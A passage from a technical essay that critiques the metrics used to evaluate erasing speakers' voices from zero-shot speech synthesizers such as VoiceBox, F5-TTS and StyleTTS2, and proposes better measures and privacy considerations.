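| SGU | 0.959 | 0.935 | 0.106 |

Both original models copy voices faithfully and score high, so a high score does not mean that the output is random. The scores are high, as we would expect from the two-voice example, because each copied voice is compared with an unrelated voice generated without a prompt.

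The differences between methods are also small compared with the effect of choosing different test speakers. Before any erasure, the original F5-TTS scored 0.925 on the speakers that Lee and colleagues would later erase and 0.908 on LibriSpeech speakers. That difference of 0.017 is about twice the gain from TGU on the same synthesizer and four times the gain from TruS. On VoiceBox, the two groups of speakers differed by 0.011 before erasure, a little under half of TGU's gain there.

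Kim and colleagues consider the original model's score ideal for retained speakers, and TGU matches it exactly. But SGU came within 0.003 of that score on VoiceBox while losing about a fifth of its similarity to those speakers, so an unchanged score is poor evidence that a model still copies voices well.

Lee and colleagues also tested several versions of TruS, and spk-ZRF barely changed even though they differed greatly in how well they suppressed a voice. Depending on which blocks of the network TruS modified, SIM for erased speakers in the training data ranged from 0.462 to 0.567, while spk-ZRF stayed between 0.926 and 0.929. When they averaged over 50 retained speakers instead of 30, the copies got closer to the erased speakers, but spk-ZRF rose slightly. For speakers outside the training data, TruS raised spk-ZRF only from 0.906 to 0.913.

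SGU on F5-TTS has the highest score. Lee and colleagues take this, together with its low SIM for retained speakers, as a sign that the model uses random voices for every speaker. The low SIM shows that the model no longer copies its prompts, but the voices may not be varied. SGU reduced the average divergence by 45 percent, from 0.075 to 0.041. If the original model's copies were about as spread out as the prompt-free voices, and centered on the same point, a collapse to one average voice would reduce the divergence by about half. A varied set of voices could produce the same reduction if the original copies were much more spread out than the prompt-free voices. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases, but listening to a few dozen clips probably could.

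TGU trains the model to respond to erased speakers' prompts in the voices the original model produces without a prompt. Its higher score is a modest sign that the training worked, because it shows that the outputs moved closer to those voices on average. The same would be true if the model had settled on a few typical audiobook voices.

### What Kim and colleagues say in its favor

Kim and colleagues' main argument for spk-ZRF is that it detects failures that SIM would miss. The model trained with KL divergence had a SIM of 0.179 for erased speakers, which looks like success, but its spk-ZRF score of 0.810 was well below the original model's 0.846. They argue that a score below the original's shows that a model has learned one overfitted response instead of random behavior, and they draw the same conclusion about the negative gradient method.

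A low score means that the outputs lie far from the original model's prompt-free voices. It doesn't show that the outputs are consistent, because a model that made a different kind of noise on every call would also score low. The KL model often produced noise, and the embedding of noise probably lies far from that of any ordinary voice. The score did flag the KL model correctly, but word error rate had already shown this failure.

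The evidence is weaker still for the negative gradient method. Its spk-ZRF score was only 0.004 below the original model's, and its SIM of 0.402 already showed that it had not erased the voices. spk-ZRF would be most useful for detecting a collapsed model that still spoke clearly, because SIM and word error rate would not reveal the collapse, but such a model could get an excellent spk-ZRF score.

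Kim and colleagues also report that the methods' scores differ significantly in an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same mean. The $F$ statistic was 807.97 for erased speakers and 116.31 for retained ones, with $p < 0.001$ for both. The differences between methods are therefore very unlikely to come from the choice of test clips alone. However, testing all the methods at once doesn't establish that any particular pair differs. It also doesn't show what the score measures, since a score based on background noise could separate the methods just as reliably.

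### Measuring diversity directly

To measure diversity, a researcher can give the erased model the same speaker's prompt many times with new noise, and compare the outputs with each other. With embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from $n$ calls, a simple measure is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D(f) = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(a_i, a_j)$$

On the scale Kim and colleagues set using real recordings, a model that always used one voice would score roughly 0.34, because two clips of the same person have an average SIM of 0.66. A model that used a new person's voice on every call would score about 0.91. The original model without a prompt would be a better upper reference than real strangers, since its voices may be more alike than theirs.

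The researcher has to calculate $D(f)$ separately for each erased speaker. Pooling the outputs across speakers would give a high score to a model that assigns each speaker a different fixed voice, even though the voice would never vary for the same prompt.

An average can fail to reveal a small set of repeated voices, so it helps to also count how many pairs of outputs a verification model accepts as the same person. If it accepts one pair in fifty, the synthesizer is behaving as if it had about fifty equally common voices. This estimate is approximate because verification models make mistakes and some different voices sound alike.

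Kim and colleagues also used the Fréchet distance to check how varied the models' speech was without a prompt. On a harder part of LibriSpeech, the original VoiceBox scored 170.2 and the TGU model 177.8, where lower is better. Comparing two halves of the real recordings gave 164.4. TGU had therefore made prompt-free speech slightly less varied or less realistic. Running the same test on speech generated from erased speakers' prompts would have come much closer to measuring what spk-ZRF was supposed to measure, though the Fréchet distance mixes diversity with sound quality.

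### Measuring independence directly

For independence, the direct measure is how well a classifier can guess the prompted speaker from the output. The details matter:

- The test clips should use prompt recordings and texts that the classifier has not encountered, so that it can't succeed by recognizing a sentence or the sound of a particular room.
- The classifier should receive the audio as well as the speaker embedding, because traces of the speaker may survive in the rhythm or the background noise.
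- The researcher should run the same test on the unmodified model, where the classifier ought to do very well. If it fails even there, failing on the erased model proves nothing.

With ten erased speakers and 1,000 test clips, guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and between 81 and 119 about 95 percent of the time. A count of 150 would therefore be clear evidence that the output depends on the prompt. A pass is less conclusive than a failure because a stronger classifier might still detect some dependence.

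Lertpetchpun and colleagues did not use spk-ZRF. They proposed Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM), a measure for a related problem, which compares each output with every erased speaker except the one in the prompt. FSSIM would detect the model that swaps Anna and Ben, while ordinary SIM would not. They report the average and the highest of these similarities.

With 15 erased speakers from the training data, the highest similarity averaged 0.91, both for the unmodified StyleTTS2 and after every erasure method tested. The paper concludes that worst-case identity leakage is unsolved. But the average was also 0.91 when the model was unmodified and each erased speaker's prompt was replaced with a retained speaker's recording, so that the outputs copied people outside the erased group. A similarity of 0.91 therefore seems to be what almost any voice gets when the comparison picks its closest match among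 14 others. With 100 erased speakers, both figures rose to 0.94, as expected with more people to match. FSSIM needs a baseline of unrelated voices, just as spk-ZRF needs one of prompt-free voices.

### Repairing the score

The comparison between an erased model and the original model without a prompt is still a good idea for methods such as TGU, which aim for exactly that behavior. The flaw is that spk-ZRF looks only at distances between the two sets of voices. Subtracting the distances within each set corrects for their spread. For an erased speaker $f$, let $A_f$ and $A_f'$ be the embeddings of two separate outputs for that speaker's prompts, $B$ and $B'$ those of two separate prompt-free outputs, and $d$ the ordinary distance between embeddings. Then

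$$E_f = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(A_f, B) - \mathbb{E}\,d(A_f, A_f') - \mathbb{E}\,d(B, B')$$

Statisticians call this the energy distance, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If $E_f$ is zero for every erased speaker, the outputs for each one have the same distribution of embeddings as the original model's outputs without a prompt. They are then just as diverse, and their embeddings do not depend on which erased speaker was in the prompt.

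In the two-voice example, $E_f$ is 0 for the random model and 0.42 for each of the midpoint, the single voice, the faithful copy and the swap, so only the random model passes, as it should. In a real test, sampling error would make $E_f$ slightly positive even for a perfect model, so the researcher would compare it with the value between two batches of prompt-free speech.

VoiceBox also allows a stricter check, because its output is fully determined by the noise and the inputs. A researcher could run the original and erased models with the same noise and speech-sound timings, giving a prompt only to the erased model. If the erased model ignored the prompt and otherwise worked like the original, both clips would have nearly the same voice. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, since the erased model might ignore the prompt but have learned to turn the same noise into a different voice.

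A shared substitute voice would fail both comparisons because it lacks diversity by design. The relevant tests for it are SIM, the classifier, and a check that every output matches the chosen voice.

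## Judging the randomness score against the retrained model

The retrained VoiceBox can serve as a test of spk-ZRF because it can still copy the voices of the ten speakers left out of its training data. Any measure of erasure should therefore rate it about the same as the original. Kim and colleagues scored both models, as well as the one they fine-tuned on the retained speakers alone. The table orders all their models by their distance from the retrained one.

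| Model | spk-ZRF, ten speakers | Distance from retrained | spk-ZRF, LibriSpeech speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the ten | 0.846 | 0 | 0.823 |
| Original | 0.846 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Negative gradient | 0.842 | 0.004 | 0.840 |
| Fine-tuned on the retained data | 0.853 | 0.007 | 0.821 |
| SGU | 0.866 | 0.020 | 0.860 |
| TGU | 0.871 | 0.025 | 0.857 |
| KL divergence | 0.810 | 0.036 | 0.838 |

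The retrained and original models have the same spk-ZRF score for the ten speakers, to three decimal places. If a higher score means better erasure, as Kim and colleagues intend, retraining erased nothing. Speaker similarity (SIM) leads to the same conclusion, so the equal scores count in favor of spk-ZRF.

The retrain criterion treats the retrained model as the ideal, so a good method should have a randomness score close to that model's. The untouched model's score matches it exactly, while TGU's is further away than any other model's except the one trained with KL divergence, which often produced noise. Equal scores would not prove that two models behave alike, but a clear difference counts against a method meant to imitate retraining.

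### The ideal score in the original paper

Chundawat and colleagues gave the retrain reading when they introduced the score for classifiers. Their example is a model that has to forget Boeing aircraft. It should still label most pictures of Boeings as aeroplanes, because it has learned what aeroplanes look like from other pictures. If it labelled them as animals, it would only have learned to be wrong about Boeings. They therefore consider scores near either 0 or 1 undesirable, and write that the optimal score is that of a model trained without the forget set.

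Their own image results do not meet this standard very well. For rockets on a ResNet18 network, the score was 0.87 before erasure, 0.93 after retraining, and 0.99 after their method. They describe the rise to 0.99 as a sign of effective forgetting, although it is twice the rise that retraining produced.

Chundawat and colleagues followed the standard more closely in an experiment that resembles voice erasure. A classifier used smartphone sensor readings from 30 people to recognize six activities. After being retrained without one person's data, the model still recognized that person's activities 99.13 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent before, presumably because it had learned the same activities from everyone else. Its score was about 0.72. Changing the learning rate moved the score of their own method between 0.59 and 0.96, and they judged the setting that gave 0.72 closest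 to the ideal.

Under the same rule, a developer trying to erase a voice would leave VoiceBox unchanged. Kim and colleagues had good reason to reject that, since they wanted the model to stop copying the speakers. But they kept the score without its definition of an ideal value and treated higher scores as better. That is a poor replacement because a model with a single typical voice can outscore one with random voices.

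Chundawat and colleagues also suggest using the score on a test set the model wasn't trained on when retraining is impractical. For VoiceBox, that would be the original model's 0.857 on LibriSpeech speakers. This works only if removed speakers would score the same after retraining as speakers the model never trained on. The retrained VoiceBox wasn't trained on either group, yet the removed speakers scored 0.846 and the LibriSpeech speakers 0.823. The voices or the recordings must account for the 0.023 difference, which is almost as large as TGU's entire gain.

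### How much the score moves without any erasure

The LibriSpeech column also shows roughly how much spk-ZRF can change for reasons unrelated to erasure. Neither the original model nor the retrained one had trained on these speakers. Removing three hours of other people's speech from 50,000 hours should hardly affect how a model copies the LibriSpeech speakers, and their SIM barely changed. But their spk-ZRF fell from 0.857 to 0.823, a drop of 0.034, which is larger than TGU's gain of 0.025 on the erased speakers.

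The choice of test clips cannot explain a change of this size. The $F$ statistics that Kim and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how much chance variation between clips affects each model's average. If $s^2$ is the variance of the seven models' averages, and each model spoke the same number of clips, the standard error of one average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{F}}$$

This gives about 0.0007 for the erased speakers and 0.0015 for the LibriSpeech speakers. Another set of clips would probably move the averages by only a few thousandths.

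So the cause must be in the models themselves or in how the researchers scored them. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain it, but the fine-tuned model, which started from the original model's weights, scored 0.821, almost the same as the retrained model. The published figures don't show whether this is a coincidence or whether the two models share some feature that changes their speaker embeddings without changing the voice, such as slightly different sound quality.

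Kim and colleagues' rule is that retained speakers should keep the randomness score they had under the original model. The retrained model does worse by this rule than the negative gradient and KL models, although it still copies retained speakers well and the other two had lost about a third of their similarity to those speakers.

The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison for TGU than the fully retrained one. TGU adjusts the original model, and its LibriSpeech score stayed at exactly 0.857, so there is no sign of drift. The fine-tuned model also started from the original, and its training continued for 145,000 steps. On the ten speakers, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.007 without stopping the model from copying them, while TGU raised it by three to four times as much.

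Correcting for drift by subtracting each model's change on LibriSpeech speakers from its change on the ten makes the score less useful. TGU still gains 0.025, but the retrained model now gains 0.034 and the fine-tuned one 0.043, so the two models that kept copying the ten speakers score higher than the one that stopped.

Lee and colleagues found much less drift on F5-TTS. Fine-tuning it on the retained data changed the score by 0.001 for the ten speakers and by 0.003 for LibriSpeech speakers. TruS, their method of steering the model while it runs, raised the score by 0.004, barely more than those changes. TGU's gain of 0.008 is somewhat larger, and SGU's gain of 0.034 is much larger. However, they did not retrain F5-TTS from scratch, and two full training runs may differ more than a model and its fine-tuned copy.

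### What more training runs would settle

One trained model per method is enough to establish a very large effect, such as the drop in SIM that TGU caused for the ten speakers. But a difference of 0.025 in spk-ZRF could be due to chance, because nobody knows how much the score would vary if Kim and colleagues trained the same models again.

Their analysis of variance does not answer this, because it covers variation between clips but not between training runs. Its within-group degrees of freedom, 1,188 for the erased speakers and 768 for the others, can only come from counting test clips. Kim and colleagues generated every clip with three random seeds in their 2026 study of successive requests, which measures variation within one model's speech but not variation between models. Chundawat and colleagues ran their method five times, and the spread in accuracy was below one percentage point,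 but they give no spread for the score.

A better experiment would have three parts:

1. Train the original VoiceBox several times on all the data, changing only the random seed. The spread of scores shows how much spk-ZRF varies with no erasure.
2. Train several models without the ten speakers. This would show whether the tie at 0.846 was luck, and whether the score for LibriSpeech speakers falls every time. If it does, the fall is not random and needs an explanation.
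3. Apply TGU several times to each original model and record the gain over that model. Comparing each erased model with its own starting point removes most of the variation from the first stage of training.

The third part matters because comparing unrelated models would take a great deal of compute. The only pair of full training runs differs by 0.034 on LibriSpeech speakers, which suggests a standard deviation of about $0.034/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.024$, though an estimate from one pair could easily be wrong by a factor of several. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 0.025 four times out of five would take about 15 models in each group, each trained for 500,000 steps. A smaller synthesizer would make the experiment feasible.

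### What later papers did with the score

Of the three 2026 papers on erasing speakers from zero-shot synthesizers, only the one by Lee and colleagues reports spk-ZRF. They use it much as its inventors did, treating higher scores as better for erased speakers.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues do not mention it. They describe earlier work as relying mainly on raw speaker similarity, and object that similarity is hard to interpret because its range depends on the verification model. They still report similarity, but add AUC, which they compute from the similarity scores, and their own measure, FSSIM.

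The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues doesn't include spk-ZRF in its main text or appendices. This is the most surprising omission, because three of its four authors also worked on the paper that introduced the score. The 2026 objective also drops the earlier rule against a fixed style and only requires the output not to sound like the erased speaker. The paper reports only SIM and word error rate. Based on 200 pairs of real recordings, it counts a SIM above 0.32 as a failure to forget and a SIM below 0.46 as a failure to retain.

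The paper gives no reason for leaving the score out, so the omission is not evidence that the score's inventors lost confidence in it. The study assumes an honest provider and does not consider attempts to recover an erased voice, which makes traceability less of a concern. Still, unlikeness is the only one of the three properties that researchers try to measure in all these papers.

### Revealing who asked for erasure

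Retraining has one advantage over every method that suppresses a voice, which is that a retrained model handles a removed speaker like any other speaker it wasn't trained on. If someone prompts it with a recording of Anna, it copies her voice, and the copy reveals almost nothing about whether she asked the company to remove her recordings.

With the TGU model, the same person could compare the output with Anna's recording. The model still copies other speakers well, so a mismatch strongly suggests that she asked for erasure. A substitute voice would reveal the same thing, and a refusal would reveal it without any comparison.

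A better training method cannot remove this problem. If a synthesizer copies everyone else, it has to respond differently to Anna's recordings than to a stranger's to protect her, but it has to respond in the same way to keep her request secret. The AUC that Lertpetchpun and colleagues try to raise can be read as a measure of disclosure, because it is the probability that an outsider, given one similarity score from an erased speaker and one from a retained speaker, correctly picks out the erased speaker by choosing the lower score.

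Like the classifiers Chundawat and colleagues warn about, a synthesizer that answers ten particular people in random voices must still hold the information it needs to recognize them. Someone who can inspect the weights might find traces of that information. *RULER* (2026), which examines unlearning through a model's internal representations, tested a version of the incompetent-teacher method. The erased models passed checks of their outputs, but when the forget set was 1 percent of the data, the method pushed the forgotten records further from the retained ones than any of four other methods did. The experiment used one random seed and no speech, so it only hints at what might happen in a synthesizer.

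How much an outsider learns depends on whom they test. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has asked for erasure, and that a test flags 95 percent of them. It also flags 1 percent of everyone else, because the synthesizer copies some voices badly. If the outsider tests strangers at random, a flagged person has only about a 1 percent chance of having asked for erasure. If the test flags three separate recordings of the same person, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 99 percent. Errors for one voice are probably not independent, but the outsider could check for false alarms by giving the recordings to another synthesizer that copies voices equally well.

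For most people, the protection is probably worth this disclosure. An outsider needs a recording of Anna to run the test, and with a retrained model, that recording would let them produce new speech in her voice. Finding out that she opted out is usually much less harmful than faking a phone call from her. Some speakers, such as voice actors, may want everyone to know that a service will not imitate them.

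But the trade is worse for someone in hiding, because a recent erasure request could suggest that they are alive and using a particular service. They may prefer not to make one. A service could avoid this problem by copying only voices whose owners have given permission. Most voices would then be blocked, so a blocked voice would not suggest that its owner had requested erasure, but the synthesizer would be much less useful as a general voice copier.

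A method's records can also reveal who has opted out. TruS keeps a pool of speaker embeddings from everyone who has opted out so that the system can recognize them. If that pool leaked, an outsider could compare recordings with it directly, without the synthesizer.

### Matching the criterion to the request

Whether the retrained model is the right standard depends on what the speaker wants. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organization to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that its use depended on. Whether that right extends to trained models is still debated. If it does, the natural remedy is a model that the person's recordings did not influence, and a higher spk-ZRF is not evidence of that.

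Laws on voice and likeness deal with imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, against unauthorized use. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. Compliance with rules like these depends mainly on whether the output sounds like the person, and it makes little difference whether the developer ever trained on the person's recordings. Neither measure requires the replacement voice to be random.

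Papers on speaker erasure often mix requests to prevent imitation with requests to delete data. The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues opens with a family receiving a fake phone call in a relative's voice, which is a case of imitation, and then cites European and Californian rights to have data deleted. It does address deletion in one respect, pointing out that a provider violates this right if it keeps every requester's recordings in order to suppress all their voices together later. Its method therefore has to discard a speaker's recordings after processing the request. But the developer still trains on those recordings first, so they influence the resulting model.

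| What the speaker wants | What the developer should do | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove my recordings | Retrain without them | An inspection of the training procedure |
| Stop copying my voice | Suppress the voice, whether or not it was in the training data | Output that does not resemble the speaker |
| Both | Retrain, then suppress the voice using audio supplied for that purpose | Both kinds of evidence |
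| Keep my request secret | Treat the speaker like any stranger | The same quality of copy as for strangers |

The last request conflicts with the second and third as long as the service copies strangers' voices. A provider should explain this before accepting a request, because someone who chooses protection cannot undo the disclosure once an outsider has noticed it.

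## Telling erased speakers apart from retained ones

If someone wants a service to stop copying their voice, the evidence has to show that the output no longer resembles them. Papers usually report average speaker similarity (SIM), which can hide occasional copies. A model that copied the erased speaker in one call out of ten, and otherwise answered in unrelated voices, would average 0.147. This is lower than the 0.169 that Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) scored on VoiceBox, so the model would look better than TGU on the average alone.

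The same 0.147 could result if nine of ten erased speakers were fully protected and the tenth had no protection. The listener ratings make this unlikely for TGU, but only scores for each speaker could rule it out.

An average also depends on which recordings the researchers use. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the unmodified F5-TTS scored far lower on emotional speech than on LibriSpeech. If a researcher took the speakers to erase from the emotional recordings and the speakers to retain from LibriSpeech, the two groups' averages would be far apart even before any erasure.

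### Comparing the two groups clip by clip

Lertpetchpun and colleagues compare the whole distribution of scores for retained speakers with the one for erased speakers. They use the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Let $\mathrm{SIM}_R$ be the similarity between prompt and output for a random clip from a retained speaker, and $\mathrm{SIM}_F$ the same for an erased speaker. Then

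$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(\mathrm{SIM}_R > \mathrm{SIM}_F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\mathrm{SIM}_R = \mathrm{SIM}_F)$$

The test had a fair baseline because both groups came from the same corpus and the unmodified StyleTTS2 scored close to 0.5 (no separation) on speakers from its training data.

AUC uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the similarity scale doesn't change it. It also falls when a method damages every speaker's voice, damage that the erased speakers' average score alone doesn't reveal.

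But AUC doesn't catch the model that copies its target one time in ten. For the nine clips in unrelated voices, a retained speaker's copy will nearly always have the higher similarity. For the tenth, the comparison is a coin toss. The result is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

which equals the best AUC that any method in the StyleTTS2 study achieved on speakers from the training data. The opposite mistake is possible too. If all retained copies scored 0.88 and all erased ones 0.86, AUC would be a perfect 1, although the model would still be copying the erased speakers almost as well as everyone else.

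Measuring the share of clips that a verification model accepts as the erased speaker would show that both models still reproduce that speaker's voice, provided that the threshold is set using genuine recordings. For example, the threshold could be set so that the verification model accepts 95 percent of real pairs from the same person. It would then accept about 9.5 percent of clips from the model that copies the voice one time in ten, and most clips from the model with scores of 0.86 if genuine pairs scored about the same.

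### Methods and filters for StyleTTS2

StyleTTS2 represents a voice as a style vector. A diffusion model produces this vector from the prompt by refining noise step by step, and a decoder uses it to generate speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the diffusion model and froze the rest to avoid damaging the system's other abilities.

To teach the student model to answer erased speakers in retained speakers' voices, the researchers use a randomly chosen retained speaker's style as the target in every training example. In half of the examples, they replace that speaker's prompt with one from an erased speaker. If $z$ is the student's style vector and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the target, the loss is

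$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} = \|z - z_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

In the teacher-guided version, a frozen copy of the original diffusion model generates the target from the retained speaker's prompt. In the encoder-guided version, the style encoder computes the target directly from a real recording. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think the encoder gives cleaner targets, because the teacher adds its own errors.

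Either version can include a triplet loss, which compares the student's output with the target and with the style $z_{\text{neg}}$ of an erased speaker:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \|z - z_{\text{target}}\|^2 - \|z - z_{\text{neg}}\|^2 + \beta\big), \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

This loss applies only when the prompt comes from an erased speaker. It reaches zero once the output is closer to the target than to the erased speaker by the margin $\beta$. The KL-divergence loss that made VoiceBox produce noise had no such stopping point.

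The baselines are two filters that replace prompts and leave the model unchanged. The first compares each incoming prompt with every recording from the erased speakers. If any similarity exceeds 0.86, the filter replaces the prompt with a retained speaker's recording. The second, the ideal filter, makes the same replacement but uses labels that identify which prompts come from erased speakers, so it never makes a mistake.

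### Results for 1, 15 and 100 speakers

All the erased speakers in this table were in the training data. Word error rate (WER) is for their prompts.

| Method | AUC, 1 | AUC, 15 | AUC, 100 | WER, 1 | WER, 15 | WER, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Similarity filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.54 |
| Ideal filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.54 |
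| Teacher target | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Teacher target, triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Encoder target | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| Encoder target, triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 3.94 | 5.25 |

The ideal filter always replaces an erased speaker's voice with somebody else's, so the other rows should be judged against its AUC of about 0.9. Its AUC falls short of 1 because in roughly one comparison out of ten, the unrelated voice happens to score higher than a retained speaker's copy.

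The encoder target with triplet loss beat that for a single speaker, but not because it erased the voice more completely. Its average similarity to the erased speaker was 0.48, well below the 0.63 for the ideal filter's unrelated voices. WER nearly tripled, and UTMOS, an automatic 1-to-5 rating of how natural speech sounds, fell from 4.27 to 3.38. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, so the decoder receives input it wasn't trained to handle.

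Damaged audio can lower similarity scores even when the speaker is the same. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) added white noise to recordings and tested whether verification models could tell them from the clean versions. One of the models was wavlm-base-plus-sv, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues also used. Its equal error rate, which would be 50 percent if the noise made no difference, was 36 percent with moderate noise and 6 percent when the noise was as loud as the speech. Some of the drop to 0.48 may therefore reflect worse sound rather than a different voice.

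With one erased speaker, the average similarity for that speaker was 0.63 under the similarity filter, the same as under the ideal filter. But it was also 0.63 for retained speakers, down from 0.87, so the filter must have replaced nearly everyone's prompt. This suggests that the filter protected the erased speaker but failed to preserve the retained ones, whereas Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that it provides little privacy benefit. AUC doesn't distinguish between these failures, because it is about 0.5 both for a system that copies everyone and for one that copies nobody.

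Surprisingly, a filter meant to detect one person blocked almost everybody. A match with any one of that person's recordings was enough to trigger it, which makes false alarms more likely, and the threshold was probably too low for this corpus. The implementation may also have been faulty. Either way, the result shows little about how a filter with a properly chosen threshold would perform.

With 15 erased speakers, the best AUC was 0.77, meaning that in nearly a quarter of comparisons, an erased speaker's output was closer to its prompt than a retained speaker's output was to its own. In *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, which presents the same study, Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) too generously describe the result for up to 15 speakers as "strong privacy".

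With 100 speakers, the separation between erased and retained speakers nearly disappeared. The encoder target with triplet loss lowered average similarity from 0.88 to 0.72 for erased speakers, but also from 0.87 to 0.78 for retained ones.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute much of this to crowding. When many erased speakers are close together, pushing the output away from one can push it toward another. That could explain why the triplet loss helps less with 100 speakers, but the encoder method without that loss also fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The ideal filter stayed at 0.91, so unrelated replacement voices were still easy to tell from copies. The harder part seems to be training the model to recognize prompts from 100 different people.

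The decline with 100 erased speakers could also come from too little training on each one. The researchers trained for 60,000 steps in every experiment and used an erased speaker's prompt in half the examples. When they erased one speaker, all of those prompts came from that speaker, but when they erased 100, each speaker supplied only about 1 percent of them. Training the 100-speaker model for longer would show how much of the decline comes from this.

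### Resembling another erased speaker

Neither SIM nor AUC would notice a model that answered one erased speaker's prompts in another's voice, which is what Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) is meant to detect. Let $e(u)$ be the speaker embedding of an output $u$, $f_u$ the erased speaker whose prompt produced it, and $\bar{e}_s$ the average embedding of speaker $s$. The average version is

$$\text{Avg-FSSIM} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{s \in F,\; s \neq f_u} \cos\big(e(u), \bar{e}_s\big)\right]$$

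and the maximum version keeps only the closest match:

$$\text{Max-FSSIM} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\max_{s \in F,\; s \neq f_u} \cos\big(e(u), \bar{e}_s\big)\right]$$

Both are meant to be low, and neither exists when only one person is in the forget set.

With 15 speakers from the training data, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for both the untouched model and the ideal filter. This score therefore probably reflects a crowded embedding space, in which almost any voice has a close neighbor among 14 others.

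*Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) defines a measure of this effect for voice locks, the "worst-case false alarm rate with N impostors", in which the attacker is the closest match to the target among $N$ speakers instead of a random stranger. If a system accepts 5 percent of strangers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 51 percent for 14 strangers and over 99 percent for 99. Max-FSSIM also takes the closest match, so it should rise with the size of the forget set even if nothing leaks.

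A control with real recordings would help researchers interpret the score. They would compare recordings of people in neither group with the same 14 erased speakers and note each person's highest similarity.

- If unrelated real voices also average about 0.91, Max-FSSIM is measuring the crowd and not the model.
- If real voices score much lower than the ideal filter's output, the synthesizer's voices are probably too much alike, or the verification model is responding to the sound of synthetic speech.
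- If an erased model scores clearly higher than both, its outputs are drifting toward the people it should avoid.

Only the encoder target with triplet loss lowered Max-FSSIM by much. It brought the score down to 0.81 for 15 speakers from outside the training data, but WER on their prompts was 18 percent.

With 100 speakers, Avg-FSSIM was 0.70 for both the untouched model and the ideal filter, but 0.74 for the teacher-guided method. The teacher-guided outputs were therefore slightly closer to the erased speakers as a group than ordinary voices are. This could happen if the model produced something like an average voice, although the study did not measure how much the voices varied.

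### One verification model and no listeners

The threshold of 0.86 comes from example code in the documentation for Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, which includes a comment that the best threshold depends on the dataset. It would not work with WavLM-TDCNN, the verification model used in the VoiceBox experiments, because two genuine recordings of the same person have an average similarity of only 0.66 under that model.

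The 0.86 threshold works poorly on these recordings, even with its own verification model. Before any erasure, StyleTTS2's copies of the single unseen speaker averaged 0.85, so the threshold would reject a typical copy. The ideal filter's unrelated voices averaged 0.91 against their closest match among the erased speakers, so the threshold would accept them. However, comparing a clip with an average embedding tends to give higher scores than comparing it with another clip. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that Avg-FSSIM stays below 0.86, but it was already below 0.86 for the untouched model.

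AUC corrects for differences in scale between embedding models, but the models can still disagree about which voices are closer. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scored three synthesizers with four embedding models. Under two of the models, one synthesizer was consistently furthest from the target speakers, often by a wide margin. Under the other two, the three synthesizers scored almost equally, and their order kept changing. A ranking of erasure methods could also depend on which embedding model is used.

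Carbonneau and colleagues found that wavlm-base-plus-sv had an error rate of 5 percent when separating one speaker from the rest in a collection of clean read speech, the highest of the seven models they tested. They also found that such models mostly capture pitch and timbre and largely miss rhythm and speaking rate. If a synthesizer gave an erased speaker a new timbre but kept her way of pausing, the similarity score would be low, but her family might still recognize her.

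Lertpetchpun and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single verification model and no listeners. This limitation matters most for FSSIM, which compares different people with each other. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well verification models make such comparisons. Listeners had rated the similarity of 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers calculated how closely each model's ranking of the pairs matched the listeners'.

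Across 35 combinations of five model types and seven loss functions, a model's error rate in verifying speakers had almost no correlation (+0.07) with how well it agreed with listeners. The loss function affected agreement much more. Additive-margin softmax, which Microsoft used for wavlm-base-plus-sv, gave the worst agreement for all five types, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. The best losses reached 0.40 to 0.50.

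Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the "closest" erased speaker in Max-FSSIM may often not be the one a person would pick. However, they did not test Microsoft's model, and with only about two ratings per pair, even a perfect model could not have matched the listeners exactly. SIM between a prompt and a copy is better justified, because verification models are trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

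A listening test for erasure should include people who know the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues note that strangers have trouble judging habits such as rhythm and pronunciation. A fake phone call to a relative also works only if the relative believes the voice is the speaker's.

### Where one voice ends and another begins

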